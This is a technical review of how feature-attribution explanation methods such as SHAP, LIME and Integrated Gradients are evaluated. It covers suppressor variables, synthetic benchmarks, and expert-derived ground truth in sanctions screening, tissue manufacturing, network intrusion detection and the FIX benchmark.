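This is zero only if *w*₁ = 1 and *w*₂ = −1. But the covariance of *x*₂ with the target is Cov(*n*, *y*) = 0, so *w*₂ reflects how much noise the model has to subtract from the marker, not any link between sex and the disease. No other pair of weights does as well, so this value isn't an accident of training.

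For both kinds of patient with the disease, the model's output is 1 and the average output is 0. The two versions of Shapley values explain this difference as follows:

| Patient | Interventional: marker, sex | Conditional: marker, sex |
|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ = 2, *x*₂ = 1 | 2, −1 | 1, 0 |
| *x*₁ = 0, *x*₂ = −1 | 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |

For the second patient, the interventional values attribute the whole diagnosis to sex. The marker reading of 0 gets no credit because it is exactly average, although it is worrying for someone of that sex. The conditional values give sex half the credit for this patient but none for the first, because a reading of 2 is enough to establish the disease.

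### How common methods treat suppressors

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives what many methods produce for a more general version of this problem. The noise in the two features follows a bell curve, with standard deviations *s*₁ and *s*₂ and correlation *c*. The best linear model then has weights in the ratio 1 to −*c*·*s*₁/*s*₂, so the suppressor can easily have the larger weight. With *c* = −0.8, *s*₁² = 1 and *s*₂² = 0.15, the weights are 0.44 for the informative feature and 0.90 for the suppressor, so keeping only the top-ranked feature would keep the suppressor and drop the informative feature.

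Gradients, LIME, Integrated Gradients, permutation importance and both versions of SHAP give the suppressor some importance. The Pattern method doesn't, because it measures each feature's covariance with the model's output. In the four-row table, this covariance is 1 for the marker and 0 for sex. FIRM also gives the suppressor zero importance, because it measures how much the average prediction changes with a feature's value, and the average prediction here is the same for both sexes.

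Tests that remove features have the same problem. In the example, removing the sex column lowers accuracy from 100% to 75%, so a test such as ROAR would give a higher score to an explanation that ranks sex highly.

The 2021 study by Wilming and colleagues measured the effect in a larger experiment, with 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths. Each image had 64 pixels, which a linear model treats like the columns of a table. A signal that differed between the two classes appeared in the upper-left and lower-left corners. A distractor unrelated to the class appeared in the upper-left and upper-right corners, so a model could use the upper-right pixels to remove the distractor from the upper-left ones. Only pixels related to the class counted as true features.

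The researchers scored each method by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true feature gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5. At the strongest signal, the models classified almost perfectly, and Pattern and FIRM came close to an AUROC of 1. LIME and two permutation measures levelled off at a median of about 0.6. A version of SHAP that accounts for correlated features did moderately well. The permutation measures gave more importance to the corner with only the distractor than to the corner with only the signal.

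These results don't show that LIME or SHAP described the models wrongly. The standard was based on the data, and the models' own weights also highlighted the upper-right corner, so an explanation that matched those weights perfectly would have been penalized for highlighting that corner.

*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) extends the test to nonlinear problems. Its 64 × 64-pixel images contain T-shaped and L-shaped blocks. In the linear and multiplicative tasks, the class depends on whether the image has a T in one place or an L in another. In the third task, the shapes' position and rotation vary between images. In the fourth, an XOR task, both shapes are always present, and the class depends on whether they have the same sign. Each task comes with three backgrounds: independent noise, smoothed noise and photographs. Smoothing correlates neighbouring pixels, so background pixels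 can become suppressors.

The design avoids a pitfall found in graph benchmarks. A network can recognise the T class by the absence of an L, so Clark and colleagues counted both positions as true features in the first two tasks. They also measured the share of total importance that falls on true pixels, which doesn't penalise an explanation for including only some of them.

The researchers tested 16 explanation methods on up to three kinds of model, all with average accuracies above 80%. In most cases, explanations scored worse with smoothed noise than with independent noise. Fainter shapes might account for some of the decline, because the researchers adjusted the strength of the shapes so that the models could solve each task. In the multiplicative task, the shapes had a weight of 0.64 with independent noise but only 0.04 with smoothed noise. The XOR task is a cleaner comparison, because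 the weight was 0.1 with both kinds of noise and accuracy was almost perfect.

With smoothed noise, a simple edge-detection filter outperformed nearly all the explanation methods in the XOR task and the task with moving shapes. The filter has no access to the model, so its score can't reflect fidelity to the model. The filter probably benefited from the smooth background, where the outline of a shape is almost the only sharp edge.

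### Should an explanation mention the suppressor?

In *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024, updated April 2026), Haufe, Wilming and colleagues argue that, at least for most purposes people have in mind, a method should mark a feature as important only if that feature is statistically related to the target. They propose this as a minimum requirement, which they call the statistical association property.

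Their main concern is what people infer from an explanation. A doctor who sees "sex" at the top of the list might conclude that the disease is linked to sex or, knowing that it isn't, reject a good model. An auditor might suspect discrimination, although the model uses the column to remove the effect of sex from the marker. In the four-row example, deleting the column would make the predictions worse. A model with only the marker has to treat every reading of 0 alike, so it either misses every sick patient of one sex or wrongly diagnoses every healthy patient of the other.

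Haufe and colleagues also question what it means for a model to "use" a feature. The output *x*₁ − *x*₂ is statistically independent of sex. If something in the real world changed a patient's normal level, the marker reading would change with it, so the output would stay the same.

One reply is that the model does use *x*₂, because its output changes if someone edits that cell alone. Suppose a clerk enters the wrong sex for the patient with a reading of 0. The output switches from 1 to −1, and the hospital misses the disease. An explanation must mention sex to reveal the cause of that error. The critics accept much of this. In 2021, Wilming and colleagues included *x*₂ among the features that influence the model and said that knowing these features could help with debugging. Haufe and colleagues agree that a developer who wants to drop unused columns needs to know which ones the model uses.

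Both sides agree on the arithmetic, but the association requirement is a data-based standard and the reply is a model-based one. Readers may assume that an explanation that meets the model-based standard also meets the data-based one. Giving sex a label such as "used to adjust the marker reading" would prevent this better than including or omitting it without comment.

### Why the two Shapley versions don't settle it

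*True to the Model or True to the Data?* presents a choice that looks similar, matching interventional Shapley values to questions about a model and conditional values to questions about the world, but its experiments concern a different kind of feature. In one, researchers trained a linear model on health data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years, leaving out body mass index (BMI). The interventional value for BMI was zero, but the conditional value was not, because BMI is correlated with features in the model.

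Another experiment used data from an online lender. For each applicant, the researchers ranked the features by Shapley value and set up to ten of them, in that order, to their averages. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This was bound to happen, because in a linear model the interventional value is the feature's weight times its distance from the average, which is how much the log-odds change when the feature is set to the average. The experiment shows that interventional values are useful for choosing which features to change to lower the predicted risk, but it isn't independent evidence that they are better.

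BMI was related to the outcome but absent from the model, whereas a suppressor is in the model but unrelated to the outcome. Conditional values don't solve that problem, as the patient with a reading of 0 showed:

| Feature | In the model? | Predicts the label by itself? | Interventional credit? | Conditional credit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMI in the mortality model | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Suppressor | Yes | No | Yes | Usually |
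| Either input of XOR | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Researchers also disagree about which version to use in general. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend interventional values for almost every purpose, because using conditional values confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer conditional values for risk management, because interventional ones require evaluating the model on combinations that never occur. One such combination in the medical example is a reading of 2 with sex coded −1.

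The last two rows of the table are a problem for the association requirement. Neither input of XOR predicts the label by itself, so a strict reading would forbid an explanation from naming either, even though together they determine the label. *XAI-TRIS* avoids this problem by also accepting features that the designer has linked to the label by construction. That works for synthetic data but not for real tabular data, where no designer specified the links.

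### Attempts to separate suppressors from interactions

Recent work has tried to fix the methods. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) presents PatternLocal, which extends the Pattern idea to explanations of single predictions by nonlinear models, and compares it with LIME on the *XAI-TRIS* images. Haufe and colleagues report that such extensions have improved results on nonlinear benchmarks. But the PatternLocal researchers tuned the settings to one of the scoring measures, which requires a list of the true pixels. On a real table, they would have to choose the settings without such a list.

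PatternLocal and similar methods relate each feature to the target separately. In *cc-Shapley*, Martin and Haufe (2026) object that this misses features that matter only in combination, and they instead use knowledge of what causes what. Haufe also co-wrote the PatternLocal paper, so this is partly a group revising its own proposal.

Its main example is a blood test for diabetes that a patient takes after ignoring the instruction to skip breakfast:

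*G* = 85 + 0.4·*C* + 40·*Y* + *U*

*G* is the glucose reading, *C* is the carbohydrate in the breakfast, *Y* is 1 for the 15% of patients with diabetes and 0 for the rest, and *U* is random noise with a standard deviation of 10. Breakfast doesn't affect who has diabetes. But for a reading of 135, the formula implies a 66% chance of diabetes after an average breakfast (*C* = 60) and only 3% after a larger one (*C* = 85), because the larger breakfast explains the high reading. Conditional Shapley values therefore make a large breakfast appear to protect against diabetes.

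Martin and Haufe's cc-Shapley values change how the calculation treats the other features. The importance of breakfast depends on what it would reveal about diabetes if someone had set the glucose reading by hand, rather than what it reveals once the reading is known. A reading set by hand carries no information about breakfast or diabetes, so breakfast gets zero. The glucose reading still gets credit for what it reveals once breakfast is taken into account. Inputs of an XOR rule also keep their credit, because they cause the label.

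In the earlier medical example, sex would get a score of zero for both patients with the disease, and the marker would get 1 for the first and 0.5 for the second. This removes the suppressor but loses one of the main attractions of Shapley values, because the second patient's scores no longer add up to 1, the difference between the prediction and the average.

The correction can matter for informative features too. In a simulated example where a high BMI raised the risk of diabetes, ordinary Shapley values showed it lowering the risk, while cc-Shapley values correctly showed it raising the risk. However, cc-Shapley fits new models to the data for each feature and each set of other features, so it describes relationships in the data, not how an existing model uses its inputs. A hospital that wants to know how its own model would respond to a wrongly recorded breakfast still needs a model-based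 explanation.

The method also requires a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which others. The researchers had one for their simulations and for a real dataset of protein measurements. Most data tables have no such graph, and Martin and Haufe say that obtaining a valid one often requires expert knowledge.

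## How do experts' judgements become true features for a table?

Causal graphs are hard for experts to provide, so researchers who want an expert-based standard usually ask only which columns matter. They still have to decide what the answer should cover and what form it should take. For example, a loan officer could rate every column for one applicant, sort the columns of the whole table into levels of importance, or list the columns that indicate a particular kind of fraud.

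| What experts provide | What it covers | What a tester can check |
|---|---|---|
| A signed rating for each feature | One row | Direction, ranking and roughly the size of each score |
| A level of importance for each feature | The whole table | A coarse global ranking |
| A list of relevant features | One class of rows, or the whole table | Whether the explanation includes the right features |

More detailed judgements take experts more work. Rating 19 features in each of 753 rows requires 14,307 judgements, while a short list for the whole table may take a single conversation. The University of Würzburg's *Our paper "Data generation for explainable occupational fraud detection"* describes an attempt to avoid this work entirely by simulating a company's data, including labelled cases of fraud.

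### Rating every feature of a transaction

Banks have to check payments against international sanctions and hold back suspicious ones. *SancScreen* (Jakobs, Kotthaus and colleagues, 2022) presents data from a real screening system, in which each row is a transaction labelled STOP or GO. Of the 19 features, 14 are yes/no indicators, most of which record whether something in the transaction, such as a name or an account, matches an entry in reference data. The other five are numeric, such as the number of countries involved. The meaning of three indicators is a trade secret, so outsiders can't judge whether the ratings for them make sense.

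Specialists in sanction screening rated every feature of 753 transactions on a scale from −3 (very much for STOP) to +3 (very much for GO), with 0 for a feature that pointed neither way. They rated the features in relation to the correct label, not a model's prediction. If a model stops a harmless payment, a faithful explanation shows which features led the model to stop it, while the experts' ratings show why it should have gone through.

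The researchers trained a random forest and a neural network on other transactions and tested both on a million more, of which only three were suspicious. Both models caught all three. The neural network also flagged 22,083 harmless transactions. The paper reports this as a 22% error rate, but 22,083 out of 999,997 is 2.2%. The random forest flagged 15,657, or 1.6%. The paper doesn't report the models' accuracy on the 753 rated transactions, so it isn't clear how often the models' and the experts' explanations were for different decisions.

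Jakobs and colleagues compared the ratings with eight configurations of explanation methods. They used Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values for any model, once with a baseline of all zeros and once with training data as the background. They used TreeSHAP, a fast version for tree models, in its interventional and conditional forms. They also used Integrated Gradients with a baseline of all zeros, and Expected Gradients, which averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines.

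They measured the distance from the ratings in three ways: Spearman's footrule, cosine distance and a Hamming distance. The last of these depends on how many features the explanation and the expert put in different categories (positive, negative or zero). The table lists the methods from closest to farthest by median distance:

| Model | Measure | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Footrule | Kernel SHAP (zeros), Kernel SHAP (data), TreeSHAP (interventional), LIME, TreeSHAP (conditional) |
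| Random forest | Cosine | TreeSHAP (conditional), Kernel SHAP (zeros), Kernel SHAP (data), TreeSHAP (interventional), LIME |
| Random forest | Hamming | Kernel SHAP (zeros), Kernel SHAP (data), LIME, TreeSHAP (conditional), TreeSHAP (interventional) |
| Neural network | Footrule | Integrated Gradients, Kernel SHAP (zeros), DeepSHAP, Expected Gradients, Kernel SHAP (data), LIME |
| Neural network | Cosine | Integrated Gradients, Kernel SHAP (zeros), DeepSHAP, Expected Gradients, Kernel SHAP (data), LIME |
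| Neural network | Hamming | Kernel SHAP (zeros), Integrated Gradients, Kernel SHAP (data), LIME, DeepSHAP, Expected Gradients |

A method with an all-zero baseline was closest to the experts' ratings in five of the six comparisons. In the sixth, conditional TreeSHAP was closest by cosine distance, but it was farthest by footrule. Hamming distance separated the methods most clearly. On the random forest, even the worst explanation from Kernel SHAP with zeros was closer to the ratings than the median explanation from Kernel SHAP with training data.

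Nearly all the differences between methods were statistically significant, but the tests treat the ratings as fixed. The paper doesn't report how many experts took part or how well they agreed. If two experts would have rated the same transaction very differently, another expert's ratings might have ranked the methods differently. A method also can't reasonably be expected to match the ratings more closely than a second expert would, and without a measure of agreement, readers can't tell how close that is.

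There was also no random control or comparison with another transaction's ratings. The experts never rated an account match as a point in favour of GO and usually rated a name match as one, so an explanation that only reproduced such patterns might score fairly well.

### Why an all-zero baseline looks like an expert

Jakobs and colleagues suspect that Kernel SHAP with zeros and Integrated Gradients did well mainly because of the baseline, since most of the features are binary. The arithmetic supports this because, as in the XOR example, a feature that is 0 in both the row and the baseline gets a score of zero, so the explanation gives no weight to matches that did not occur. With training data as the background, an absent match usually gets a small nonzero score, because its absence distinguishes this transaction from some of the others.

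Suppose a model adds up five features to get a score for GO. A transaction has a name match and an account match but no address or city match, and its details appear on two internal lists. The ratings in this example are invented too:

| | Name | Account | Address | City | Lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value in this row | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Average in the training data | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2 |
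| Weight in the model | 0.5 | −3 | −2 | −1 | −0.2 |
| Expert's rating | 1 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley values, zeros as baseline | 0.5 | −3 | 0 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Shapley values, training data as background | 0.05 | −2.85 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |

For a weighted sum, each Shapley value is the weight times the difference between the row's value and the baseline or average, so both explanations are exact. With a baseline of zeros, the scores have the expert's sign for four of the five features, compared with three for the version with training data. On the paper's scales from 0 to 1, the footrule distance is 0.17 with zeros and 0.50 with training data, while the cosine distances are almost the same, at 0.01 and 0.03. This is because the cosine distance depends mostly on the large account score and very little on the small scores for absent matches.

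The Hamming distance is even stricter about small scores, since it treats a score as zero only if it is within 0.00000001 of zero. Giving an absent match a score of 0.001 is as wrong by this measure as giving it 3. This probably contributed to the clear lead of Kernel SHAP with zeros.

The real ratings are consistent with this. Almost all transactions have a 0 for the account match, yet the experts never gave that feature a positive rating, so they evidently didn't regard the absence of a match as a reason to let a payment through. That is a sensible way to answer the rating question, but the scale doesn't specify what to compare the transaction with. Someone asked how this transaction differs from an average one might well have mentioned the missing city match.

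Agreement with the experts in *SancScreen* depends partly on how the bank happened to name its columns. Suppose the programmer stores "no account match", "no address match" and "no city match" instead, so that every 1 in those columns becomes a 0 and every 0 a 1. The information is the same, and a model with adjusted weights makes the same predictions. But with zeros as the baseline, the account now scores 0, although it is the main reason to stop the payment, while the address scores +2 and the city +1. The scores with training data as the background don't change.

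The same baseline can explain a result that seems to contradict the ranking. The experts called one feature, "Unique Lists", irrelevant in 96% of the annotations. This feature, which the paper's list of features seems to call "Unique hits", counts how many internal datasets contained information from the transaction. Jakobs and colleagues counted how often each method gave it a score within 0.01 of zero. Kernel SHAP with zeros and Integrated Gradients, the best methods in the main test, were among the worst on both models. Methods that used training data as the background tended to do better.

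In the example, the number of lists is 2, which is also the average, so it gets no credit when compared with typical transactions. Compared with zero, it gets credit for both lists. The real feature also varies little, so a zero baseline probably gives it credit in many rows where its value is ordinary. A baseline of zeros helps with indicators that are usually 0 but hurts with counts that are usually above 0.

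Even the methods with a training-data background often gave the feature a non-zero score. Jakobs and colleagues suggest that the models sometimes relied on it despite its irrelevance, and that developers could discourage this during training. The example supports only the first suggestion, since its model does use the number of lists. The explanation with zeros shows this, but the one with training data does not for a typical row. The explanation that matches the experts more closely is therefore less accurate about whether the model uses this feature.

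Another disagreement is easier to attribute to the models. The experts rated "Bank hits" as either uninformative or a reason for STOP, but the explanations for both the random forest and the neural network suggested an effect towards GO. Because the pattern appeared in both models, it probably comes from something they both learned from the same training data rather than from a fault in one explanation method.

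Other studies confirm that no baseline is best everywhere. *Evaluating feature relevance XAI in network intrusion detection* (University of Würzburg, 2023) evaluates SHAP on detectors of network attacks. SHAP could give high-quality explanations, but only with a carefully chosen baseline. Default settings and common choices that suited one detector did not suit others.

In *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026) replaced the all-zero reference with a real training row close to the model's decision threshold. They then measured how well each method's scores correlated with the change in a neural network's output when they set important features to their averages. Over four datasets, the average correlation fell from 0.57 to 0.43 for Integrated Gradients and rose from 0.51 to 0.54 for DeepLIFT, which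 put DeepLIFT ahead.

Their work also uses expert knowledge to write rules for which rows are possible, rather than to judge which features matter. For example, a maximum can't be smaller than the mean, and a connection that doesn't use the TCP protocol can't have TCP flags. If the table has a separate yes/no column for each protocol, a row of zeros breaks such a rule because it describes traffic with no protocol. Experts can probably agree on these rules more easily than on feature importance, but the rules only restrict which comparisons are sensible and don't provide a list of true features.

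### Agreeing on levels for a whole table

Ratings for every row make sense when the features that matter differ from case to case. For a production process, it may be enough to know which settings matter in general. In *Matching the expert's knowledge via a counterfactual-based feature importance measure*, Alfeo, Cimino and Gagliardi used more than 650 test results from Koerber Tissue, which makes machines for producing tissue paper. The task was to predict whether the finished paper's bulk would be low, medium or high, and separately to predict the same for its resistance.

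The researchers brought together experts in tissue production and analysts of machine data, who had to agree on one of three levels of importance for each feature:

| Level | Bulk (15 features) | Resistance (17 features) |
|---|---|---|
| High | Product type, number of layers, regular or structured paper | Product type, number of layers, regular or structured paper |
| Medium | Paper weight, method of joining layers, embosser model, rewinder model, top and bottom embossing motifs | Paper weight, strength in both directions, ratio of dry strengths, top and bottom embossing motifs |
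| Low | Strength and elongation in both directions, hardness of the top roll, ratio of dry strengths | Elongation in both directions, thickness, hardness of both rolls, method of joining layers, embosser model, rewinder model |

This format produces a single list with no record of individual opinions. If one expert thought roll hardness mattered a lot and the others talked them out of it, the table shows only "low". *SancScreen* doesn't report agreement between experts, whereas this procedure removes disagreement before anyone can measure it.

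Alfeo and colleagues used the levels to compare SHAP with their own global method, BoCSoR (Boundary Crossing Solo Ratio). BoCSoR works on rows that lie close to the boundary between two of the model's classes:

1. For each such row, search in the direction of its nearest neighbours from the other class until the model's prediction changes.
2. Take the point where it changed and restore the row's original value for one feature.
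3. If that alone brings back the original prediction, count the feature as relevant for this row.
4. Repeat for every feature and every selected row. A feature's importance is how often it was relevant.

To compare a ranking with the experts' levels, the researchers split it into three groups of the same sizes as those levels. For bulk, the three highest-ranked features count as high, the next six as medium and the last six as low. The score is the share of features placed in the same level the experts gave them.

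The order within a group makes no difference, which is fair because the experts didn't specify one. More than three million rankings of the 15 features would get a perfect score. But the measure ignores how serious a mistake is. If a method swaps product type with paper weight, two features are in the wrong group and the score is 13/15, or 0.87. The score is the same if it swaps product type with roll hardness, even though the experts placed those two features two levels apart.

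Guessing scores better than one might expect. A random ranking puts a feature in the correct group with a probability equal to the group's share of all features, so its average score for bulk is

(3² + 6² + 6²)/15² = 0.36

and for resistance it is (3² + 6² + 8²)/17² = 0.38. The paper has no random control, so these are the values to keep in mind when reading its accuracies.

Both methods matched the experts better for bulk than for resistance. Alfeo and colleagues attribute part of this difference to the neural network, whose average F1 was 0.82 for bulk and 0.71 for resistance, so the blame problem arises here too. The paper's comparison of the two methods is inconsistent. It reports that BoCSoR was always better, but also that SHAP did better for one of the three bulk classes. Its final statement, that BoCSoR was more accurate in most of the configurations, is consistent with the SHAP result.

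The comparison also uses one list of levels for several explanations. The researchers explained each class separately, by having the model distinguish it from the other two, but the experts had given each feature a single level for bulk as a whole. The settings that make paper unusually bulky may differ from those that make it unusually flat, and the experts had no way to express this.

Redundant features are another difficulty, because an expert who rates columns one at a time judges each by itself, but a model may not need all of them. For resistance, the experts rated the strength of the raw paper in each direction as medium, and gave the same rating to the ratio of the two dry strengths. The two strengths probably give a model most of the information in the ratio, so an explanation that describes the model accurately might rank the ratio low and score worse as a result.

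The researchers also tested BoCSoR on five tables from the UCI repository: handwritten digits recorded with a pen, satellite images, image segments, letters and zoo animals. Nobody had supplied levels of importance for these, so they could only compare BoCSoR's rankings with those from four other methods. They measured similarity with the WS coefficient, which gives the top ranks the most weight and is 1 for identical rankings. Similarity to SHAP's rankings ranged from 0.82 on the pen data to 0.96 on the image segments.

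Alfeo and colleagues conclude that BoCSoR's rankings have "some degree of reliability". The evidence for that is weak, because methods can agree by making the same mistake, such as handling correlated columns badly. A low similarity also doesn't show which method is wrong. On the pen data, BoCSoR's similarity with permutation importance was only 0.59. Applying the WS formula to random rankings of 16 features gives about 0.52 on average, so the two methods agreed only slightly more than chance would predict. If the researchers had collected expert levels for the pen data, they could at least have shown which ranking was closer to the experts' judgements.

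The UCI tables do support the claim that BoCSoR was much faster than SHAP. It took 0.5 seconds on the pen data, compared with 73 for SHAP, and measuring this doesn't require true features.

### Naming a few features that matter

With levels, experts still have to judge every column. Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues (2025) gave security analysts at Tallinn University of Technology in Estonia a shorter task in *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification*. The university's intrusion detection system raises far more alerts than anyone can investigate, so the researchers trained a neural network to separate important alerts from irrelevant ones.

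The analysts named five features that determine whether an alert matters:

- the identifier of the rule that triggered the alert
- how often that rule is triggered per day
- how common the identifier is among similar alerts
- how similar the group of alerts is to others overall
- whether a clustering algorithm regards the group as an outlier

Kalakoti and colleagues compared this list with explanations for 2,000 alerts. They counted how many of the analysts' features each method placed in its top five, and calculated what share of the total score went to those features. They also measured faithfulness to the model by replacing random groups of features and checking whether the scores predicted the change in the output.

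| Method | Analysts' features in the top five (share) | Share of total score, average | Share of total score, standard deviation | Faithfulness correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.68 | 0.78 | 25.28 | 0.76 |
| LIME | 0.53 | 0.62 | 9.70 | 0.42 |
| SHAP | 0.47 | 0.65 | 3.83 | 0.40 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.18 |

The first column is the most useful. On average, DeepLIFT's top five included 3.4 of the analysts' features, while Integrated Gradients' top five included only 1.7. With roughly 40 columns in the table, a random top five would include about 0.6, so all four methods did better than chance. The paper describes the results as "strong alignment", which is generous for methods that missed about half of the analysts' list or more. Integrated Gradients came last, although it was among the closest to the experts in *SancScreen*.

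The "share of the total score" isn't a proper share, because a proper share lies between 0 and 1 and can't have a standard deviation of 25. The formula adds signed scores, so positive and negative scores can cancel. If the analysts' features have a total score of 0.30 and the others −0.29, the "share" is 0.30/0.01 = 30. With 2,000 alerts, a standard deviation of 25.28 gives DeepLIFT's average a standard error of about 0.57, several times its lead over SHAP. The researchers' significance tests compare ranks and are less sensitive to extreme values, but they still rank this flawed quantity. Using absolute scores would have produced a proper share.

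The four methods rank in the same order by faithfulness as by how many of the analysts' features they place in the top five. We would expect this if the network, which classified 99.6% of the test alerts correctly, had learned to use much the same features as the analysts. However, four methods on one dataset are too few to establish this explanation, and the faithfulness test depends on a replacement value.

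### A separate list for each kind of attack

Different attacks can leave different traces, so one list of features can't be right for every alert. For example, a flood of requests that overwhelms a server looks nothing like a slow search for open ports. *Evaluating Explanation Quality in X-IDS Using Feature Alignment Metrics* (Alquliti, Karafili and Kang, 2025) therefore uses a separate list for each type of attack in CICIDS2017, a public dataset of network traffic.

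They took the lists from two public knowledge bases run by the research organisation MITRE, rather than interviewing experts: ATT&CK, which catalogues attackers' techniques, and D3FEND, which catalogues defences. They matched each attack in the dataset to a technique in ATT&CK, followed the links to D3FEND's methods for detecting it, and added detection advice and real-world examples. From this they worked out which columns should matter.

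Using knowledge bases has the advantage that many specialists have contributed to them and anyone can consult them. But they describe suspicious behaviour, not the columns of a particular table, so the researchers had to decide which columns matched each behaviour. Two teams could start from the same advice and choose different columns. For two types of attack, infiltration and bots, the researchers identified no columns.

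The test applied SHAP to a random forest, a deep neural network and a CNN-BiLSTM, which combines layers for spatial and sequential patterns. For every correctly classified attack, the researchers compared the *k* highest-ranked features with the list for that attack and calculated precision, recall and F1. They averaged the results within each attack type, then across types.

The table shows average recall. The last column, which isn't in the paper, gives the expected recall of a random ranking. This is *k*/78 whatever the length of the list, assuming the dataset has its usual 78 features.

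| Top *k* | Random forest | Deep neural network | CNN-BiLSTM | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| 40 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.51 |

Alquliti and colleagues conclude that the neural networks' explanations are closer to expert knowledge than the random forest's. Comparing each explanation with a random ranking makes the difference clearer. The random forest's top 20 features include no more of the expected columns than a random ranking would, and its top ten include fewer. The deep neural network's explanation is well above chance from the start. The CNN-BiLSTM's is only slightly above chance at first but includes the most expected columns by *k* = 40, though a list of 40 features is too long for an analyst to use.

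The study explains all three models with SHAP, so it compares models rather than explanation methods. The random forest's low scores could mean that the model relies on other columns or that SHAP ranks its columns badly, and the scores don't show which.

Precision has a different problem, because its maximum depends on the length of the list. The list for denial-of-service attacks has ten features, one of the longest, while the one for port scans is short. If a list had only two features, even a perfect explanation couldn't score above 0.4 for precision in the top five. The deep neural network's average precision of 0.30 at *k* = 5 is therefore less poor than it seems. With a list of ten, recall is limited instead, to 0.5 at *k* = 5. Setting *k* to the length of each list would remove both limits, and the researchers mark that point, *k* = 10, when they plot the results for denial of service.

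The paper reports a recall of zero at every *k* for infiltration and bots, the two attacks with empty lists, although recall is undefined (0/0) when there is nothing to find. These zeros apparently don't enter the overall averages. If two of the six attack types the paper names always scored zero, average recall couldn't exceed 0.67, yet the CNN-BiLSTM reaches 0.82.

A model that detects an attack must be using some column, so an empty list can't be true of it. Alquliti and colleagues recognise that the lists may need refinement and recommend adjusting them with user feedback. This is sensible if the feedback comes from specialists who haven't seen the model's explanations, because revising a list after seeing which columns SHAP ranks highly will improve agreement between the two whether or not the explanation is right.

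El-Mahmoud and colleagues also used a separate list of six to eight features for each attack, on a related dataset, CSE-CIC-IDS2018. They measured how much of each list appeared among the 15 highest-ranked features and found that the best combination of model and explanation method differed between attacks. Averaging over all attacks could make one combination seem best in general.

The categories in the standard also have to fit the categories the model learns. In *Leveraging Explainable AI Methods Towards Identifying Classification Issues on IDS Datasets*, Lanfer, Sylvester and colleagues (2023) trained a random forest on NSL-KDD, an older intrusion dataset that groups individual attacks into a few broad classes. SHAP's global explanations differed substantially from what domain knowledge suggested. When the researchers retrained the model on individual attack types, the same method's explanations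 matched domain knowledge better.

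## What can experts specify when the input is an image, a text or a signal?

The sanctions specialists could rate "account match" because somebody had already turned part of a payment into a meaningful feature. In a photograph taken during an operation, the features are pixels, and a surgeon can't say whether one pixel matters because a single pixel means almost nothing. The same is true of one brightness reading from a telescope, and often of one word. Surgeons think about organs, and astronomers about the weeks in which an object brightens, so experts have to say which inputs belong together before they can say which features matter.

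### Groups that experts would recognise

In *The FIX Benchmark* ("Features Interpretable to eXperts"), Jin, Havaldar and colleagues (2025) worked with experts in cosmology, psychology and medicine to define the units those experts use in six datasets. Each unit is a group of pixels, words or time points. A method divides each input into groups, and the benchmark measures how closely they match the experts' units.

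| Dataset | Task | A group is meaningful if | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallbladder surgery | Find where it is safe to cut | It matches the liver, the gallbladder or the area between them | Surgeons' outlines |
| Chest X-rays | Identify diseases | It matches one of 14 structures, such as the heart | Outlines from a pretrained model |
| Mass maps | Estimate two properties of the universe from a map of its matter | It contains only voids or only clusters | Formula |
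| Supernova | Classify objects in the sky that change over time | Brightness in one colour band follows a straight line, with few gaps | Formula |
| Politeness | Rate messages in four languages | Its words resemble one category of polite or rude words | Formula |
| Emotion | Label the emotions in Reddit comments | Its words express strong and similar emotions | Formula |

Jin and colleagues call the outlines explicit expert features and the formulas implicit ones. Someone has to draw outlines on every image, and the surgical dataset has only 1,015 images. A formula is written once, and the one for mass maps covers 110,000 maps, but a formula includes only what the experts could express in numbers.

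The mass maps show how this works. Cosmologists distinguish voids, which are large regions with little matter, from clusters, which are small and dense. The formula counts a pixel as void if its value is below zero and as cluster if it is more than three standard deviations above zero. A group's score is

(1 − *H*/2) · (share of its pixels that are void or cluster)

where *H* is the entropy of the mixture, which is 0 if all of those pixels are of one kind and 1 if they are half and half. A group with 71% void and 0.8% cluster pixels scores 0.69. The first factor, called purity, never falls below 0.5, although the paper's text gives it as 0 for an even mixture.

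For politeness, the experts' knowledge comes from word lists that earlier research compiled for each language, covering categories such as apologies or expressions of gratitude. A language model converts each word into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The score is the average similarity between the group's words and the closest category.

The emotion formula is flawed because it gives any word on its own the highest possible score. It places each word on a plane according to how pleasant and how intense it is, with the standard emotions on a circle. The score is tanh(*e*^(−*S*·*R*)), where *S* is the words' average distance from the circle and *R* is their average distance from each other. For a single word, *R* is 0, so the score is always 0.76. Jin and colleagues give "puppy" as a word that may accompany joy without expressing any emotion, yet "puppy" alone would score 0.76.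 Single words averaged only 0.118 in their tests, so something besides the published formula must have affected the results.

A different weakness of the chest X-rays is that a pretrained model drew the anatomical outlines, because Jin and colleagues couldn't find a dataset with both outlines and disease labels. Radiologists do refer to these structures in their reports, but none marked them on these images.

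### Calculating a FIXScore by hand

For explicit features, the match between a proposed group *g* and the experts' outlines is the best overlap with any outline *e*:

match(*g*) = max |*g* ∩ *e*| / |*g* ∪ *e*|

Each input *i* then gets a value *aᵢ*, the average match of all the groups that contain it, or 0 if no group does. The FIXScore is the average of these values over all *d* inputs:

FIXScore = (1/*d*) Σ *aᵢ*

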